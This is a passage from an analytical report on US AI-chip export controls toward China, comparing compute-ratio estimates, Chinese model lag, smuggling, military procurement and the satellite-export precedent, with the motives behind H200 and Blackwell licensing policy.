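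By 4 December the rule was still in force, and China had not announced any countermeasure. A week after the threat, it had extended the suspension of the mineral ban. In a syndicated report carried by NDTV, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, advised Beijing not to reimpose its limits on rare earths because that would wreck the truce. She said China's relationship with Trump was its best hope of stopping further controls. Some of Trump's officials had driven the latest controls, so punishing the United States might have strengthened those officials.

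The short extension also keeps the threat close. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and both suspensions end in January, when a more hostile Congress takes office. By then the three export-control bills may be law. Washington added to the pressure on 25 November by announcing plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and China's Commerce Ministry again reserved the right to respond.

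### Did the controls cause the drive?

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued on Townhall that "overly restrictive Biden-era controls" had helped create the opening for Chinese chipmakers, and cited Huawei's 572,000 units. He compared the bills now before Congress to a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to change the law.

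China was working to make its own chips before the US restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and a year later its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for replacing foreign components. The chip designer Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei's first Ascend 910 went on sale in 2019. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* dates its successor, the 910B, to 2022, and finds that it offered the same performance for the price as Nvidia's H100. Since an accelerator takes years to design, the October 2022 rule can't have prompted the 910B.

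Earlier American measures may have helped China's chipmakers. Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and stopped TSMC from supplying it in 2020. Those decisions gave Huawei an urgent reason to find Chinese factories to make its chips, and gave other companies a warning.

The US controls since 2022 affected Chinese chipmakers mainly by changing who would buy their chips. Chinese internet companies had little reason to choose Huawei's Ascend chips while they could order Nvidia's A100s. Hugging Face noted that the controls correlated with faster Chinese chip production, but the correlation doesn't show how much of the increase was due to US controls and how much to Chinese policy. After August 2025, China was also rejecting American chips that the US would have allowed Nvidia to sell there. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled between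 the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, when both governments were limiting Nvidia's sales.

Tiahrt also leaves out the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and already has more orders than it can fill, so another order from Alibaba would raise its prices more than its output. Higher prices pay for new factories and research, which could matter a great deal later. For now, though, the US controls limit Huawei's production while also bringing it customers.

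The satellite comparison is weak for the same reason. European companies could already build good satellites in 1998 and only needed to replace some American parts, whereas Huawei still depends on foreign memory for most of its output. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese HBM production grows through 2030. A guaranteed home market would then be worth much more to Huawei, because the company could make enough chips to supply it.

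## What the controls have locked in: the cases compared

Since October 2022 Washington has withheld, rationed or sold AI technology in eight main ways, and Beijing has added limits of its own.

| Case | Who lost access | Who gained | Mechanism | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits of 2022 | Chinese buyers of A100s and H100s | Chinese buyers of A800s and H800s | Licences above two thresholds | Nvidia sold near-equivalents for a year |
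| Chip limits of 2023 | Chinese companies training large models | Chinese companies running models on H20s | Lower thresholds | H20s sold freely until April 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Well over 100 countries | 18 partners and big American cloud companies | Quotas | BIS dropped it after four months |
| Gulf agreements | Countries with little to trade | The UAE, and Saudi Arabia to a lesser extent | Licences in return for investment | Approved UAE buyers have no cap |
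| H200 licences | Chinese companies without approval | About ten approved Chinese companies | Case-by-case review and a 25% tariff | About 100,000 chips delivered |
| Blackwell ban | China | Buyers almost everywhere else | Refusal of licences | Still in force, with a statute pending |
| Rule on rented chips | Chinese customers of foreign data centres | American cloud companies in Southeast Asia | Licences above 12 million TPP | Existing rentals have until February 2027 |
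| Machine and memory controls | Chinese chipmakers | Their foreign competitors | Licences and allied controls | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's output |
| China's import limits | Chinese AI developers | Huawei and other Chinese designers | Import licences and official advice | Most approved H200s stayed out |

Many of the rules on finished chips failed within two years because Nvidia designed around them or politicians reversed them. The controls on memory and chipmaking machines have mostly tightened, and they account for much of China's shortage of AI chips.

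### What denial has to assume

The argument for lock-in by denial needs four premises:

- Compute largely decides who has the best AI.
- China cannot replace the chips that Washington withholds.
- The controls hold, so few of those chips get through.
- The resulting lead lasts.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, also expects a lead in compute to grow by itself, through the revenue and research it makes possible. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research rather than for training and running its public models. A country short of chips would therefore run fewer experiments and train smaller models.

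### From 5 to 1 to 31 to 1

Estimates of the American lead vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. In Epoch AI's 2025 list of large AI systems, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of 5 to 1. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to trace where AI chips had ended up since 2022. It estimated that 72 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

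Counting by owner gives a wider gap. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent, about 14 times as much. But the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which on Epoch AI's median estimate made up about a third of China's compute. Adding them would raise China's share to nearly 8 per cent and lower the ratio to about 9. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio between 9 and 12.

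The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's Chinese data as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest. The true ratios may therefore be somewhat smaller.

All these figures describe chips already in place. The gap in new production is much larger, and the dispute over sales is mainly about that gap.

### What sales would do to the ratio

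The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) how sales of the B30A, the halved Blackwell, would change the compute each country gained in 2026. It measured output in B300s, the faster Blackwell model, and expected American companies to make the equivalent of 6.89 million and Chinese companies 167,000. It assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China.

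Suppose a share s of American output reaches China and factories cannot make any more to compensate. The ratio of American to Chinese gains is then

R = 0.75 × (1 − s) × 6,890,000 ÷ (167,000 + s × 6,890,000)

With no sales or smuggling, R is 31. If smugglers take 4 per cent of American output, it drops to 11. The first few per cent lower R the most because China makes so few chips itself.

In the institute's moderate scenario, China buys the same share of Nvidia's output as before the 2022 controls, and the ratio is about 4. In its most extreme scenario, every American chip company sells comparable chips to China, and China ends up ahead by 1.1 to 1. By the formula, China would have to buy about 41 per cent of all American output to draw level. That is hard to imagine, because American companies were queuing for the same chips.

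The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeated the exercise for the H200. It estimated the American advantage without exports or smuggling at 21 to 49 times, depending on whether developers can use Blackwell's 4-bit speed. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce it to between 1.2 and 6.7 times (the body of the study gives 1.3 as the lower figure). These scenarios assume that China spends as much on H200s as it would have on B30As but gets only 70 per cent as much compute. They also assume that Beijing lets the chips in, but it mostly did not allow them.

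The next table replaces the scenarios with real numbers from the 2026 licensing records. It keeps the American side fixed because most of the H200s could have come from stock. Based on TPP, each H200 counts as 0.26 of a B300, and each of the 300,000 approved AMD chips counts as 0.35. The last row treats every requested chip as an H200.

| Chips sold to China under licence | Ratio without smuggling | Ratio if smugglers bring in the equivalent of 4% of US output |
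|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 12 |
| About 100,000 delivered | 27 | 11 |
| 879,868 approved by May 2026 | 12 | 7 |
| 3,444,160 requested | 5 | 4 |

The actual sales hardly changed the ratio, but granting every request would have changed it a lot. Carnegie had made much the same point in advance, arguing that it mattered whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand of these chips or several million.

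The assumption about smuggling makes a bigger difference than the deliveries, and it looks high. Four per cent of American output equals about a million H200s in a single year, while Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. The institute may also have underestimated Chinese production. Epoch AI later put Huawei's output for 2026 at 880,000 H100 equivalents, or about 230,000 B300s, which lowers the ratio without sales or smuggling from 31 to 22.

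A sale can also cost American buyers chips. In Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the think tank calculated that making 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, which use the same memory. In TPP, the loss compared with China's gain is

(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,800) ≈ 1.7

When memory is scarce, the United States would lose 1.7 times as much compute as China would gain. This applies only to new chips, and the institute found little evidence that selling old stock would deprive Americans of anything. But Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s for China in early 2026 before reportedly switching the capacity to Rubin.

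### A lag of about seven months

Chinese models are closer to the American frontier than they would be if compute alone decided capability. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, Epoch AI found that they had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026, it found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so the gap does not seem to have grown.

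The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills by testing two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

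AISI warned that its results cover only hacking and do not predict whether open models will match the big improvements that American developers made in April 2026. That caution seems justified, because The Decoder reported that in a later test AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index nevertheless declared the overall gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. A percentage of a test score is hard to interpret. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rise of only 19 per cent over 29 months of rapid progress. If Stanford's scale behaves similarly, a 2.7 per cent lead amounts to about four months, and the two sources'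 estimates of the gap are close.

### Why a large gap in chips makes a small gap in models

Part of the explanation is arithmetical. Suppose the effective compute behind the best models grows by a factor g each year, and a rival with equally good methods always has 1/k as much as the leader. The rival reaches any given level after a delay of

lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

The Institute for Progress says that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If better methods also make each operation three times as useful every year, a rough but plausible figure, g is 15. A rival with a tenth of the compute would then be 10 months behind, and one with a thirtieth would be 15 months behind, so tripling the gap in compute adds only five months to the lag. This weakens the denial argument, because when progress is fast, even a very successful control delays a rival by only months.

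On the same assumptions, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only about 5 to 1. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show much larger gaps.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
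| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored about as well as Grok 3 with roughly one-ninetieth of the training compute. Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5 with a sixteenth of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. Chinese developers must therefore be getting more performance out of each operation, at least on these tests.

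They could do so partly by learning from American models. One technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The Decoder mentions it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's uneven results. A distilled model may do well on familiar kinds of test but badly on the hardest tasks, so a general index could understate the lag. Distillation also depends on someone else building the stronger model, so it helps a follower stay close but not overtake.

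National totals are also a poor measure of the compute available to individual developers. Epoch AI points out that frontier laboratories probably don't use most of the world's AI compute. Much of the American total is used for ranking videos, serving advertisements or doing work for other businesses. A Chinese laboratory competes with OpenAI's or Google's research budget, and it can use a large share of its own chips for one training run.

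The compute gap is clearer in business. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese customers also pay less for software, so chips explain only some of this difference. But serving hundreds of millions of users takes compute every day, and a company can't avoid that need through distillation.

### Replacing the chips, and leaks in the controls

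The best-supported premise is that China cannot replace American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

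A single Chinese company might still gather enough chips to train one very large model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. At the 30 per cent efficiency Huawei reported for training Pangu Ultra MoE, a training run of 10²⁶ operations there would take about seven weeks. The internet company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. China's chip shortage therefore limits how many such projects it can run at once more than it prevents any single one.

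The controls have held much less well. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, smuggling has given the country 50% more compute than it would otherwise have had. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI thinks this discrepancy is consistent with smuggling.

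Some Chinese developers may have used Blackwells too. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that the models were trained on Blackwells. The patterns do not show where the chips were. A developer could have rented them in Malaysia, which was widely thought to be legal before November 2026, so this is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of smuggling. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates do not count such rentals. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented chips were important.

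The remaining premise is that the lead lasts. If the loop from chips to revenue to research were strong, Chinese models should have fallen further behind since 2023, and they have not. The loop could still be starting, since American companies installed most of their new capacity in 2025 and 2026, and its full effects may take another year or two to appear. So far the controls have helped make a lead in chip production durable but have not produced a widening lead in models.

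### What dependence has to assume

The case for selling chips to China holds only if American sales slow Chinese chipmakers, Chinese developers stay on CUDA, and Beijing lets them do so. The developers' dependence must also give Washington some leverage.

Tom's Hardware reported that officials had seemingly come to believe that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence. The Institute for Progress disagrees, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so an American sale adds to China's compute without replacing a Chinese chip. The institute cited a forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as much silicon for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first, and saw no reason why imports would change SMIC's plans.

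This is convincing until Chinese factories have enough memory and begin to need customers, which may happen after 2028.

The evidence for the premise about CUDA is stronger. Leading Chinese companies still train mostly on Nvidia chips, and SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that even DeepSeek processed most of its tokens on Western hardware. But licensed sales don't fully explain this. Programmers who rent a Blackwell in Johor or buy a smuggled H100 also write CUDA code, so gaps in the controls have kept developers on Nvidia's platform even while Washington blocked sales.

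China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*. But Nvidia's Chinese revenue rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion over the same period, so the share fell because sales elsewhere grew faster.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell later. In October 2025 Huang said it had gone from 95 per cent to zero. He evidently meant data-centre accelerators, since IDC still put Nvidia's share at 34 per cent for the first half of 2026, probably because it counted weaker graphics cards as well. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about four times as many chips in China as Huawei in early 2025, but only 1.2 times as many a year later.

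The premise that Beijing would allow the imports failed most clearly. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes two sides in the Chinese debate. Commentators in the "buy" camp argue that China should get the best chips it can, because a shortage of computing power is the main obstacle to its AI development. Officials accepted part of this argument when they let some companies import H200s for training, but they kept most of the chips out to protect Chinese suppliers.

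There is also little sign that Nvidia's chips give Washington leverage over Beijing. When Nvidia stopped H200 deliveries in November 2026, Beijing made no visible concession to get them back. In 2025 it was China that put pressure on Washington, using its rare earths.

The argument fits the UAE much better. Its government wants American chips, it has no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to protect, and Washington got investment and influence over G42 in return. But this means dependence has worked best with a country that was never likely to overtake the United States in AI.

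### What the Chinese army buys

BIS based its 2022 controls on military uses, which are hard to observe from outside, though public procurement records give a partial view. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 individual AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. American companies, including Nvidia and Intel, had designed nearly all of them. The report found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies.

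In January 2024, Reuters looked at later tenders and found that military bodies and state universities were still buying small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, had bought six A100s in May 2023. An army unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and one H100.

These quantities are tiny, and no licensing system will reliably stop a buyer who needs six chips. The records also leave out secret purchases, so they cannot show how many chips the army has in total. But they suggest that Chinese military users preferred American chips when they could get them, at least up to 2024.

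A limit on large clusters could also affect the army, because the army can use models that civilian companies train. By October 2025 Reuters had seen a dozen tenders from military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek. A published model is free to download and takes far fewer chips to run than to train. If Washington wants to keep advanced AI out of Chinese weapons, its limits on civilian laboratories therefore probably matter more than its ban on military customers. This is also the best security argument against treating Alibaba's or Tencent's H200s as purely commercial.

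### The satellite precedent

Competitors did exploit the American export controls on satellites, which Todd Tiahrt used as a comparison. In the 1990s American satellite makers helped investigate failures of Chinese rockets, and Congress feared that their advice would improve China's missiles. From March 1999 a new law put commercial satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons exports. A French or Canadian company then needed State Department approval for parts that it had previously bought with little trouble.

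Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with an "ITAR-free" satellite that it said contained no controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of these from 2005. According to Tiahrt's account in Townhall, the Defense and State Departments later concluded that the rules were harming American industry and national security. The departments could not change the rules on their own because Congress had written them into law.

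Critics of chip controls rarely mention how this story ended. American officials found controlled American components in the supposedly ITAR-free satellites. In 2013 the components' manufacturer, Aeroflex, agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that included exporting such parts without approval, and Thales Alenia discontinued the line. The same year Congress let the president relax the satellite rules for most countries, but it kept the ban on exports to China. Washington thus concluded that it had been wrong to burden its allies, but it never accepted that it should sell satellites to China.

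The closest parallel for AI chips is therefore a rule that restricts friendly countries, such as the Diffusion Rule or the licences that BIS now requires for Malaysia and Brazil. Those countries have done nothing to deserve a ban and may look for a supplier that does not need American permission. The Match Act creates a similar risk by putting Dutch and Japanese toolmakers under US law. The comparison is much weaker for the Blackwell ban, which applies to a rival that was already trying to replace American chips.

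The other big difference is supply. A country that wants to avoid American AI chips in 2026 needs another supplier that can sell them in large numbers, and Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. The satellite controls left Alcatel free to buy factory equipment, whereas the controls on chipmaking machines and memory restrict Huawei's ability to expand. If those controls weakened, the analogy with satellites would become much stronger.

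Tiahrt's warning about statutes is fair, but the planned Blackwell ban has one safeguard that the satellite law lacked. It may expire after 18 months unless someone extends it.

### Was lock-in the aim?

US policy may have had other motives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) concluded that reopening H200 sales while Congress considered limits on cloud access had sent "mixed signals" about Washington's goals.

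Revenue may be one reason President Trump allowed sales, since he has stressed the government's cut each time. The sums have been small. A 25 per cent duty on the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold China in one quarter would be about $600 million, which is less than an hour of federal spending. He may have expected much more, since the duty would bring in $12.5 billion a year if Chinese companies spent the $50 billion a year that Huang talked about. But if revenue were the main aim, the government would not have capped the number of chips at half of American purchases.

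Bargaining with China explains the H20's return in 2025 better than either lock-in theory does, because the return was linked to rare-earth magnets. The H200 decision also followed a summit between Trump and Xi, and a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* calls the arrangement a licensing agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". The H200 was a poor choice of concession, because Beijing refused most of the chips. The rule on rented chips, issued three days before the next summit, fits this explanation badly unless officials meant it as something to trade away.

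Personal influence also played a part. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times described the H200 decision as a sign of Huang's close relationship with Trump. The administration was divided. Marco Rubio and other advisers opposed selling Blackwells, while Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule.

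The H200 policy looks like a compromise between these camps. Approving 879,868 chips conflicts with the aim of denying Chinese companies compute. But the policy also adds a 25 per cent tariff, which makes Huawei's chips more competitive and so weakens Chinese companies' dependence on Nvidia. Neither Chinese buyers nor American chipmakers could expect the policy to last.
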